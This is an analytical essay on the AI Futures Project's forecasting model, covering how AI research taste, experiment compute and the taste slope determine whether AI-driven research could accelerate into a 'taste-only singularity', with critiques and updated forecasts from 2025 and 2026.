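AI research differs from his example because it needs experiments. Greenblatt therefore thought the argument should be about compute and how far skill can reduce the need for it. He guessed that much better taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He based this on a guess that an AI company's best employees use compute 10 times as well as its median employee, and on the assumption that the trend continues well beyond the human range. Kokotajlo agreed with Greenblatt's answer and stood by the forecast.

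Newman accepted most of this. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he acknowledged that he had misunderstood what the forecast meant by a superhuman AI researcher. He still had trouble believing the very high speed-ups, but said his intuition might be wrong.

Greenblatt's answer doesn't settle when AI will acquire taste, because he assumes an AI that already has excellent taste. One of the forecasters disagreed that taste would come well after coding. He argued that software projects lasting months, like research, are vague and give few clear signs of success along the way, so AI can't learn to manage them from quick automatic tests alone. By the time it could do all of a laboratory's coding, it would therefore have acquired much of the judgement that research requires. He added that taste is a fairly general skill that doesn't depend on mastering many separate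 activities.

This reply makes a very long delay less likely, but the forecast still includes a delay, because in it the first AI to match the best coders has below-average research taste. If that AI did not already match the best researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected people working without AI help to take about four years to build one that did. In their simulation, AI help reduced the median to about four months. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI with mediocre taste could speed up the research that improves its taste, and the compute bottleneck makes such a speedup harder.

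The December 2025 model represents this disagreement with an explicit parameter. The user sets how good an AI's taste is when it first automates all coding, and a lower setting lengthens the time before AI fully automates research. Someone who shares Newman's view can choose a low value, which they couldn't do in a model that included taste in a single measure of capability.

Newman himself later described taste as one way around the limit. In *When Decades Become Days*, he showed how AI might achieve a 2,500-fold speed-up. It could choose experiments that are 10 times as informative, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that ruin half of them and run each with a twenty-fifth of the compute (10 × 5 × 2 × 25). He thought any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

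### How far labour can replace compute

Economists have tried to estimate the strength of the bottleneck from how AI companies spend money. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research compute and labour, which measures how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

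If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and enough labour can make up for scarce compute, but if σ is below 1, they are complements and a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping. The elasticity σ equals 1/(1−ρ), where ρ is the parameter in the throughput formula, so the AI Futures Project's ρ of −0.155 gives a σ of about 0.87 between its adjusted inputs.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, in two versions of their model. When they measured the research input as raw compute, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity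 is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments at the scale of the largest models became more expensive. For example, if the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow 100-fold, an experiment at a fixed scale costs a tenth as much, but one at the scale of the largest models costs 10 times as much. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. If the input is raw compute, its price was falling, so this shift is what we would expect if compute could replace labour. If the input is frontier-scale experiments, their price was rising, so the shift suggests that the companies couldn't do without them.

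| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The last row is an exception, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their checks. With a different calculation of compute prices, the raw-compute version also gives a σ below 1, close to the AI Futures Project's value. Its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be slightly above 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is less precise, with a standard error of 0.67. The evidence that labour can easily replace compute is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests.

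The version with frontier-scale experiments has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change. The raw-compute version relies less on this assumption, but if it were correct, taking the size of training runs into account wouldn't change the estimate, and in fact the estimate changes completely.

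Other modellers have simply chosen a value. To illustrate the problem, Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2 and equal weights for labour and compute, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the starting pace. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a Cobb–Douglas function, the borderline case in which σ is 1 and there is no ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute among several possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the question to future research.

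Whitfill and Wu assume that all labour is of the same quality, so their estimates don't measure taste separately. They mention careful choice of experiments as one way more labour could replace compute, which makes it part of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. The AI Futures Project keeps taste outside the throughput formula, so better choices of experiments can raise research effort even if σ is low.

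One term in Whitfill and Wu's model resembles taste. They multiply the number of frontier-scale experiments by x, which represents how much a researcher can learn from smaller ones. If experiments at a thousandth of the full scale were just as informative, x would be 1,000. They hold x constant. Under that assumption, a σ below 1 rules out accelerating progress unless discoveries become easier as software improves, which they consider implausible. But an AI that learned to judge which small experiments to trust would raise x, letting a laboratory run more useful experiments on the same chips.

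## How the AI Futures Model calculates taste

In the AI Futures Model, an AI's research taste depends on its effective compute. The model first places the AI on a scale of human researchers. It then converts that position into a multiplier on the value of each experiment, and averages taste across the laboratory's AIs and people. Kwa summarized these steps under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and questioned several of them.

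### The scale of human researchers

The model assumes that taste among a laboratory's human researchers is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by the same factor, whereas on an ordinary bell curve it would add the same amount. The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of a thousand, stands 3.1 standard deviations higher and has a taste of 3.70. For a researcher z standard deviations above the median:

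taste = 3.70^(z/3.1) ≈ 1.53^z

Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53. A researcher two standard deviations above the median has a taste of 2.3, and a researcher one standard deviation below it has a taste of 0.66. A few people with very good taste raise the laboratory's mean to about 1.09, slightly above the median.

### From effective compute to AI taste

The model places an AI on the same scale. Its position rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

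z = z_AC + s × log₂(E / E_AC)

E is the AI's effective compute, and E_AC is that of the first Automated Coder. The Automated Coder's position on the human scale is z_AC, and s is the number of standard deviations an AI gains with each doubling of effective compute. Kwa calls z, the AI's position on the same scale, its "research taste IQ".

The formula for human taste then converts this position into a multiplier. Because each standard deviation is worth the same factor, equal steps in z become equal percentage gains in taste, so taste is a power of effective compute:

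AI taste = T_AC × (E / E_AC)^m

T_AC is the Automated Coder's taste. The exponent m, the taste slope, is the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute. With the modellers' median parameters, m is about 0.25, which corresponds to an s of about 0.41. At that slope, doubling effective compute improves an AI's taste by 19%, and a tenfold increase improves it by 77%. Doubling taste takes about 16 times as much effective compute.

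The full model also has a ceiling on taste, which Kwa's summary leaves out. As an AI approaches the ceiling, each further increase in effective compute improves its taste by less than the formula gives. The modellers say the formula is still a good approximation around the human range.

### The laboratory's average

In the AI Futures Model, a laboratory switches to AI judgement gradually, as AIs replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs. The laboratory's taste is the mean after these replacements.

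Kwa describes the laboratory's taste as the mean of "all remaining researchers", which could have two meanings. If replaced researchers drop out of the average, an AI of median taste raises the laboratory's taste by 33%, because only the better half of the staff still counts. If their posts stay in the average at the AI's level, the same AI raises it by only 12%. The second meaning fits the rest of his description better. He says the average rises slowly while AIs replace the worst researchers, then faster as everyone starts to use the AIs' taste. An AI one standard deviation below the median would raise the average by 2% under the second meaning but by 10% under the first, which does not fit a slow rise. The first meaning would also give the AIs' own taste no weight.

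The increase is only 12% because the AI improves only the weaker half of the staff, and not by much. Those researchers have an average taste of 0.74, so raising them all to 1 adds 0.13 to the laboratory average of 1.09. The table applies the second rule to AIs at different levels, using the median slope for the last column.

| AI's position among human researchers | AI's taste | Laboratory's taste | Compared with human researchers alone | Effective compute, relative to an AI of median taste |
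|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.04 times | 0.3 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.12 times | 1 |
| 84th percentile | 1.53 | 1.59 | 1.46 times | 5.5 |
| 98th percentile | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.14 times | 30 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.39 times | 200 |

Improvements in the AI's taste help the laboratory more as the AI overtakes more of the staff. Moving the AI from the 25th percentile of the staff to the median takes about 3 times as much effective compute and improves the laboratory's taste by 8%. The next 5.5-fold increase in compute improves it by 30%, and the one after that by 47%. Once the AI has overtaken everyone, each further standard deviation improves the laboratory's taste by the full 53%.

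The last step multiplies the laboratory's taste by experiment throughput to give research effort. If AI has median taste and makes coding 10 times as fast, which doubled throughput in the earlier illustration, research effort rises to about 2.2 times its starting level (2.0 × 1.12), almost entirely because of the faster coding. If AI matches the 99.9th percentile of taste and makes coding 100 times as fast, throughput rises to 3.5 times its starting level and taste to 3.39 times. Research effort then rises to about 12 times its starting level, with throughput and taste contributing almost equally.

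### Where the parameters come from

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values rest on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Judgement plays a large part in every input to the taste calculation:

| Input | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Taste at the 99.9th percentile | 3.70 times the median | Judgement; an earlier survey of eight people gave 3.25 for the best researchers |
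| Equal value of each standard deviation | Lognormal distribution | Assumption, partly checked in a survey of 12 people |
| Automated Coder's taste | Adjustable by the user | Judgement |
| Taste slope, m | About 0.25 | Data on other skills, and a judgement that taste will improve similarly |
| Ceiling on taste | Far above the human range | Judgement |
| Laboratory's taste | Mean across researchers | Simplification |

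#### The human spread

The April 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same survey of eight people. Before they saw the answers, they guessed that a company of top researchers would progress 4 times as fast as one of median researchers, compared with the survey's 6.25 times. They also drew on conversations with researchers at AI companies and on differences in salary. Salaries are weak evidence about taste, since companies also pay for engineering skill, management and reputation.

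A modest change in the spread makes a large difference far above the median. Ignoring the ceiling, an AI nine standard deviations above the median has about 45 times the median researcher's taste with a spread of 3.70, 31 times with 3.25, and 107 times with 5.

The spread also affects how fast taste improves. The modellers express AI progress in standard deviations of human skill, so the more each standard deviation is worth, the more an AI's taste improves with a given increase in effective compute. If s stays at 0.41, a tenfold increase in effective compute improves taste by 67% with a spread of 3.25, and by 102% with a spread of 5. A survey about differences between people therefore helps determine the model's predicted rate of AI self-improvement.

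The lower half of the distribution is even less certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the gap between the worst and median researchers at a company was probably much smaller than that between the median and the best, because companies try not to hire anyone below a certain standard. They did not account for this because they lacked time. If the weaker half of the staff is closer to the median than the lognormal distribution implies, an AI of median taste raises the average by less than 12%.

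The choice of population also matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, so a taste of 1 on the model's scale is already a high standard.

#### The Automated Coder's taste

The Automated Coder's taste sets the AI's starting point on the scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland earlier guessed the 25th percentile, which corresponds to a taste of 0.75.

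Kokotajlo later checked whether the December model gave a sensible result with his own parameters. The model predicted that AI would make coding about 10 times as fast in May 2030, and that AI taste would by then have reached the level of the median researcher at an AI company. He thought this sounded about right. The check shows that the parameters agree with his intuition, but it isn't independent evidence that the intuition is correct.

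He would prefer to base the estimate more directly on coding speed. He thinks it reasonable to guess that AI's taste will be improving significantly by the time autonomous agents speed up coding by 10 or 100 times. The model instead relies on METR's time horizon, which measures the longest coding task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete reliably. The modellers extrapolate the trend in time horizons to the length they think an Automated Coder needs. That gives E_AC, the starting point of the taste curve.

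Members of the team disagreed about the required length. Lifland estimated around 130 years of human work. Kwa thought even three years was far more than AI would need to automate enough coding for experiments and taste to become the bottleneck. Another member agreed that 125 years was excessive and had chosen a lower figure. The disagreement affects taste because the user sets the Automated Coder's taste separately from its effective compute. If the true E_AC is a tenth of the estimate, an AI with a given amount of effective compute has 1.77 times the taste the model assigns it.

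#### The taste slope

The slope matters most for the speed of takeoff. According to Kwa's notes on the team's sensitivity analysis, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to s. Several other parameters, including the human spread and the Automated Coder's taste, can also lengthen this time considerably.

The modellers estimated the slope from historical data on how quickly AIs moved through the human range on various other measures. Suppose, for example, that AI systems went from the median human score on some test to the 99.9th percentile while effective compute grew 200-fold. They would have gained 3.1 standard deviations in about 7.6 doublings, or 0.41 per doubling, which matches the model's median slope. The modellers assume that taste will improve at a similar rate to the skills in their data.

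That assumption is a judgement, and it may be wrong because historical data exist mainly for skills that people know how to score, whereas good judgement about experiments is hard to check. If taste needed twice as many doublings as the other skills, m would be about 0.12, and an AI would need about 38,000 times as much effective compute, rather than 200 times, to go from median taste to the 99.9th percentile. The modellers made their estimate before Jaffe and Sherburn had tested AI taste directly.

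This method is still an improvement on the one from April 2025, which derived the rate of improvement from a guess about how many more years of research people would need to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of the total research effort spent on AI algorithms produced r doublings in the value of an AI researcher's work. In one example, they supposed that people would have done 10 years of research by the time AI matched the median researcher, and would need to do 5 more for it to match the best. Total effort would grow by half, or about 0.6 doublings, while the value of the AI's work would grow about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, which gives an r of about 4. In a second example, they supposed 10 more years instead of 5, which lowered r to 2.3.

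This r relates the AI's overall research ability to research effort, whereas m relates taste to effective compute. Both help determine whether progress accelerates, and the new estimate makes rapid acceleration less likely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the difference in that part of the forecast to the new estimate of how quickly AI taste improves.

The team treats the taste slope as correlated with the speed of progress in coding. Across many simulations with different parameter values, AI's taste tends to improve quickly in the simulations where its coding does. This is one reason the model's early takeoffs also tend to be fast.

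### Extrapolating far beyond human researchers

Kwa doubted that the exponential formula holds far above the human range. He had "no idea" whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas 50 times as good. His figure is 50 rather than the 45 given above because he treated the factor of 3.70 as covering three standard deviations instead of the more exact 3.1.

The model keeps the 2025 forecast's milestone of an AI that exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best. If the best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, the milestone lies 9.3 standard deviations above the median, where the formula gives a taste of about 51 (3.70³). On a bell curve, only about one researcher in 10^19 would reach even nine standard deviations, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The taste of such a researcher therefore can't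 be measured in any human population.

The modellers replied that the ceiling makes taste grow more slowly than the exponential formula implies once an AI is well above the human range. They also said that the formula seems to work within the human range, where they had checked it against the survey of 12 people.

In the survey results, each standard deviation multiplies research taste by 1.53, both near the top of the range and lower down. On the model's lognormal scale, a researcher at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median and has 1.72 times the median taste. The top researcher is another 1.82 standard deviations up and has 2.15 times the taste of the 90th-percentile researcher. If people were approaching a natural limit, each standard deviation would multiply taste by less near the top.

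The modellers compared the value per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the value per standard deviation between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if they are the best of 100. The lognormal distribution predicts a ratio of 1, so the answers show little sign of a limit. The modellers warned against relying much on so small a survey. The respondents were also estimating differences among their colleagues that nobody had measured.

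Even a perfect survey would cover only the first three standard deviations. Beyond those, the main argument is Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 argument for large headroom above the best humans. They began with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. By analogy, they guessed that the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary peers. They speculated that with the population of a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have about 10 times the taste of the best researcher alive.

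The December model's distribution gives a lower figure for researchers like those at AI companies. The best person among a million laboratories with 1,000 researchers each would be about six standard deviations above the median and have a taste of about 13. That is 3.4 times the taste of the best researcher in a single laboratory. A factor of 10 would require many more researchers, or a distribution with more extreme talent than the lognormal.

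Kokotajlo and Lifland's other argument is that human minds are a small part of the range of possible minds, and AI developers can change an AI's size, its architecture and the way it learns. The best possible AI could therefore have much better taste than the best possible human. On the December scale, their estimate of 1,000 times the top human's taste would be more than 19 standard deviations above the median, so a ceiling that high would allow for the AI that Kwa had in mind.

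But room for improvement doesn't determine how much effective compute the improvement takes. Above the human range, standard deviations no longer correspond to actual people, and the calculation depends only on the power law. The modellers assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute keeps improving taste by about 77% until the ceiling begins to matter. At that rate, going from median taste to nine standard deviations above it takes about 4.5 million times as much effective compute. Neither the survey nor the argument about possible minds tests whether the rate stays constant over such a range, so Kwa's doubt stands, though it doesn't tell us whether the model's estimate is too high or too low.

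### Top researchers and the average

Taking the mean assumes that every researcher chooses an equal share of the experiments. Under that assumption, the top 0.3% of researchers would account for only about 1% of the laboratory's taste, even if all of them had a taste of 3.7. Kwa thought they probably contribute more, because they can set research directions for everyone else.

For example, a laboratory of 10 people in which nine have a taste of 1 and the tenth has a taste of 3.7 has a mean taste of 1.27. If an AI with a taste of 2 replaces the nine, the mean rises to 2.17, an improvement of 71%. But if the tenth person was already choosing all the important experiments, the AI would improve the laboratory's taste very little until its own taste exceeded 3.7.

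Real laboratories are probably somewhere between these extremes. If a laboratory gave its researchers experiments in proportion to their taste, its taste under the model's distribution would be 1.31 before AI, compared with 1.09 under the simple mean. An AI of median taste would raise it by about 3%, compared with 12% under the simple mean.

An estimate in Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 2025 forecast also supports Kwa. They judged that replacing a company's actual staff with copies of its best researchers would bring only half the improvement, in multiplicative terms, of replacing an all-median staff. The survey's overall figure for the full improvement is 6.25, so each half is a factor of 2.5, and the actual company was therefore already 2.5 times as productive as a company of median researchers. Under the December model's mean, the actual staff has only 1.09 times the taste of an all-median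 staff.

The 2.5 includes engineering skill as well as taste, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if the same split applied to taste alone, the actual staff would have about 1.9 times the taste of an all-median staff (the square root of 3.70), and an AI as good as the best researcher would improve on the actual staff by another factor of 1.9. Using the mean, that improvement is a factor of 3.4. The mean may therefore underweight the best people in today's laboratories and overstate how much a laboratory gains when AI matches them.

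The modellers largely accepted the criticism. They had intended to replace the mean with another way of combining researchers but ran out of time. They thought a faithful version would be much more complicated, because each person and AI would need a separate budget of experiment compute. The correction would matter most before full automation. Once AI has better taste than every human researcher, it can set the directions too, and the laboratory's taste equals the AI's under either method.

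### People and AIs working together

The modellers also noted that they don't really model complementarity between human and AI taste. Each post in the average has either a person's taste or an AI's, so a researcher with a taste of 1.2 gains nothing from an AI with a taste of 1. In practice, the AI might notice a flaw that the researcher missed, even if the researcher has better judgement overall.

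The benefit of a second opinion depends on whether the researcher and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposed experiments are useful, and the researcher and the AI each approve all 10 but reject only half of the other 90. Either alone would approve 55 experiments, of which 18% are useful. If their mistakes are unrelated and the laboratory runs only the experiments that both approve, it runs about 32, of which 31% are useful. If they reject exactly the same experiments, the second opinion doesn't change which experiments the laboratory runs.

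The model probably underestimates how much AI helps before it overtakes the staff, because the average includes the AI's taste only where it replaces someone with worse taste. An AI with below-median taste could still improve the work of people with better taste. People could also keep helping for a time after the AI had overtaken them.

Replacing many researchers with copies of one AI could have the opposite effect, because the copies share the same blind spots. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this by reducing the speed of research to between about 25% and 95% of what it would otherwise be, an estimate they called a wild guess. Kwa's summary of the December equations contains no such reduction. In the equations as summarized, a laboratory that replaces 900 researchers with AI gets the AI's taste in all 900 posts, with no penalty for losing the researchers' different opinions about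 what to try next.

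## When better taste alone would make progress accelerate

Once AI does all of a laboratory's research, it also supplies all of the laboratory's research taste. Better taste leads to better software, which raises effective compute, which improves the next AI's taste. The AI Futures Project asks whether this loop could speed up without more chips or better coding, a case it calls a taste-only singularity.

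### The condition

The derivation starts from the growth law for software efficiency, S, with research effort written out as its two factors:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × taste × experiment throughput

Without new chips or better coding, throughput stays constant, and so does training compute. Effective compute then grows exactly as fast as software efficiency. Since AI taste is proportional to effective compute raised to the power m, it is now proportional to S^m. Putting this into the growth law and dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate:

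(dS/dt) / S ∝ S^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, the percentage growth rate of software efficiency rises as software improves. If they are equal, the rate stays constant. If m is smaller, the rate falls, though software keeps improving. This is the general condition for a software intelligence explosion, applied to a case where each doubling of software efficiency multiplies research effort by 2^m.

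The derivation leaves out the ceiling on taste. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the ceiling slows progress somewhat but usually has little effect on the time it takes to reach superintelligence.

### The ratio of successive doublings

The modellers express the strength of the loop as a ratio, b, which compares each doubling time of research speed with the one before. If throughput is constant, research speed doubles whenever taste does.

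For taste to double, software efficiency must grow by a factor of 2^(1/m). That factor is the same for every doubling, so only the growth rate changes the time required. From one doubling of taste to the next, the growth rate changes by a factor of (2^(1/m))^(m−β), which simplifies to 2^(1−β/m). The time changes by the inverse:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

A footnote in the December 2025 post gives the median case as 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1). The numbers are unlabeled, but by this formula 0.315 is β and 0.248 is m. The result is 1.21, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, and the median case has no taste-only singularity. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next four would take about 14, 17, 21 and 25 months.

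The median case narrowly misses the condition. Taste doubles once for about every four doublings of software efficiency, so the 20% delay is spread over four doublings, each taking only about 5% longer than the one before.

Now suppose that m is 0.63, twice β. Then b is 2^(−1/2), or 0.71, and if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. The times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which is why the modellers speak of a singularity, though a real AI would reach the ceiling on taste first.

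In this formula, b can't fall below 0.5, however large m is. With a very steep slope, taste doubles before new ideas become noticeably harder to find, so the next doubling takes half as long. The modellers consider this minimum a limitation of the model. The model still allows very fast takeoffs, because when b is 0.5, all the doublings together take only twice as long as the first.

### Why the slope matters so much

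A steeper taste slope shortens the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, because an AI needs less additional effective compute to reach a given level of taste and software efficiency grows faster along the way.

The table shows the combined effect for an AI that starts with the taste of the top human researcher, which is 3.7 times the median. Its taste improves to 51 times the median, the level of the model's superintelligent researcher. Compute and throughput stay fixed, β is 0.315, and there is no ceiling. Software efficiency starts at the same growth rate in every row. This rate is an illustrative assumption, chosen so that taste doubles in the first year at the median slope.

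| Taste slope, m | Ratio, b | Time to go from 3.7 to 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.124 (half the median) | 2.91 | 94 years |
| 0.186 | 1.62 | 13 years |
| 0.248 (median) | 1.21 | 5.0 years |
| 0.315 (equal to β) | 1.00 | 2.7 years |
| 0.496 (twice the median) | 0.78 | 1.1 years |

Doubling throughput would halve every time in the last column, cutting the median case from five years to 2.5. Doubling the slope instead would cut it to 1.1 years, and halving the slope would lengthen it to nearly a century. The slope's effect builds up with each doubling because the slope changes b, while throughput doesn't affect b and changes the pace of every doubling by the same factor.

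The spread of human taste also changes b, because it helps determine m. If the best researcher in a thousand had 5 times the median taste instead of 3.70 times, m would be about 0.31 and b would be about 1.02, almost exactly on the boundary.

Other inputs largely determine when the Automated Coder arrives. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for being extremely sensitive to one of these inputs, which sets whether each doubling of the coding time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing that input could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

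### The simulations, and the comparison with *AI 2027*

Since nobody knows the true values of m and β, the modellers run many simulations with parameters drawn from ranges they find plausible. Under Eli Lifland's ranges in December 2025, 38% of the simulations had a taste-only singularity. In 17%, b was below 0.7, which is at least as fast as the median case of the earlier *AI 2027* takeoff model.

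Davidson and Houlden's estimate of about 60% for a software intelligence explosion isn't directly comparable with the 38% for a taste-only singularity, because their estimate covers every way better software speeds up research, including running more copies of the AI.

Acceleration was much closer to certain in the older model. That model used r, the number of doublings in the value of an AI researcher's work for each doubling of total research effort so far. The new model's equivalent for taste is m/β, because under the growth law, doubling the total research effort raises software efficiency by 1/β doublings, and each of those raises taste by m doublings. The ratio of doubling times in the older model is therefore 2^(1/r − 1), which is the new model's formula with r in place of m/β.

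A footnote in the blog version of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists the old model's two settings of r, 2.77 and 1.56. These give ratios of 0.64 and 0.78, which the modellers round to 0.7. The new median for m/β is 0.79, below the threshold of 1.

The modellers attribute the fall mainly to their new estimate of how quickly AI taste improves, which they infer by elimination. The assumed spread of human taste grew slightly, which speeds up the loop, and they call their new estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find fairly aggressive, meaning that it favours fast progress. The old model had no explicit rate of improvement in taste, so the comparison is indirect.

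In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Under his December parameters, the new model gives a 26% chance that this step takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. Kwa's summary gives a median of five years.

The new model still gives a 38% chance that takeoff from the superhuman coder to superintelligence is at least as fast as the old model's median. The superhuman coder is an earlier and more demanding version of the Automated Coder. This figure matches the chance of a taste-only singularity by coincidence. It measures the length of takeoff and includes the effects of compute and coding.

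The assumed correlation between progress in coding and progress in taste also affects b. Of the simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below the old model's median, compared with 17% of all simulations. Some parameters also contribute to this difference by strengthening the effect of automation both before and after that milestone.

### Fast takeoff without a taste-only singularity

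The condition applies to a laboratory whose compute never grows, but in the model the laboratory's compute grows every year. According to Kwa, the model splits this compute between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions, so doubling the total doubles the amount for each.

The effect on research is large even in the median case. If coders are already abundant, doubling experiment compute raises throughput by 57% (2^0.65). Doubling training compute improves taste by 19%. Together they multiply research effort by about 1.86. Each doubling of software efficiency reduces its own growth rate by only about 5%, so growth keeps speeding up as long as software efficiency doubles fewer than about 13 times for each doubling of compute.

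The forecasts imply that a good number of simulations reach superintelligence quickly without a taste-only singularity. Since 43% reach superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder and only 38% have a taste-only singularity, at least 5% get there that fast without one. Half get there within about five years, so at least 12% do so without one. The true shares are higher if some simulations with a taste-only singularity take longer.

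A test by one of the modellers also suggests that compute matters. Kwa had noticed that changing an assumption about coding time horizons lengthened the step from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4, which puzzled him because time horizons were supposed to matter only before the Automated Coder. The modeller found that two different changes, each of which delayed the Automated Coder to around the end of 2039, both gave a takeoff of four years and two months. He concluded that the later start lengthened takeoff, mainly because compute grows more slowly by then. He added that the changes might also affect takeoff by altering how efficiently AI codes when takeoff begins.

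Better coding helps too, although it helps less as experiment compute becomes scarce. In the earlier throughput example, doubling the number of coders still added 5% to throughput after a millionfold increase in coding labour. If each doubling of software efficiency also doubled how much coding the AIs could do, that 5% would roughly offset the median case's 5% slowdown. A laboratory could then maintain its pace even with taste below the threshold and no new chips.

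*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that takeoff is faster in the new model than in the old one at a similar value of b. A brief investigation by the team suggested that growing compute was the main reason. Because compute never grew in the old model, its simulations tended towards very fast or very slow takeoffs. The new model produces fewer of both.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online discussion of the same idea, argues more broadly that improvements in research taste add to improvements in other parts of algorithmic progress, including the speed and number of AI researchers and how well they coordinate and code. The total might cross the threshold even if taste alone can't sustain acceleration. The arithmetic is correct, but the other improvements may be small when a shortage of chips delays every experiment.

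### What the forecasters themselves expect

The percentages above come from the model, and its authors adjust them before stating their own views. In December 2025, Lifland raised the model's 26% chance of a takeoff in under a year to 30%, and its 43% chance of one in under three years to 60%. According to Kwa, Lifland's median was two years and Kokotajlo's was 1.5 years.

Lifland expects takeoff to be faster than the model predicts, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware. AI could design better chips, automate their production and expand the wider economy. These changes take longer than software improvements, but he thinks a year might be enough for them to have an effect. They would matter most in the simulations without a taste-only singularity, where reaching superintelligence would otherwise depend on ordinary growth in compute. He expects unknown flaws in the model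 to make real takeoffs slower, but thinks the reasons to expect faster ones are stronger.

Kokotajlo moved his estimates in the same direction, though he trusts the model less on takeoff than on when coding will be automated. He also doubts that a late start would mean a slow takeoff, because by then labs would have accumulated vast compute and the first methods to succeed would probably use it inefficiently, leaving the AI much room to improve them. He thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about particular parameters.

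The increase from 43% to 60% shows how much of Lifland's forecast of a three-year takeoff depends on processes outside the taste equations. The adjustments behind this increase rest on judgement, so they don't show that the model is too slow.

### The 2026 updates

The project's first revision did not change the taste parameters. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) attributed the change in the forecasts mainly to faster progress in agentic coding, in which AI systems program on their own. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the forecast start of takeoff changed much more than its length.

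The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the next revision, did change the parameters. It reports that a then unpublished test by P-Zero Research persuaded Lifland that taste was improving faster than he had thought. This appears to be the test that Jaffe and Sherburn have since published, whose results also allow a direct estimate of m. Lifland raised his median slope from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's input scale, and his ratio of top to median human taste from 3.7 to 4. The test also influenced the first estimates published by Brendan Halstead, another member of the team. Kokotajlo kept his estimates because his slope was already higher than theirs.

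The update doesn't convert these figures into m. The conversion in the table assumes that Lifland's old values correspond to an m of 0.248 and that m rises in proportion to the slope and to the logarithm of the human ratio. It also uses a β of 0.315 for every forecaster, although their own estimates may differ.

| Forecaster | Slope on the input scale | Top-to-median ratio | Implied m | Implied b |
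|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, after the update | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

On these assumptions, Lifland's median case gets about two-thirds of the way to a taste-only singularity, while Halstead's and Kokotajlo's cross the threshold. A difference of about 30% in the slope is therefore enough to change whether the median forecast includes self-sustaining acceleration from taste. None of the three median values of b is close to the 0.7 in the *AI 2027* model.

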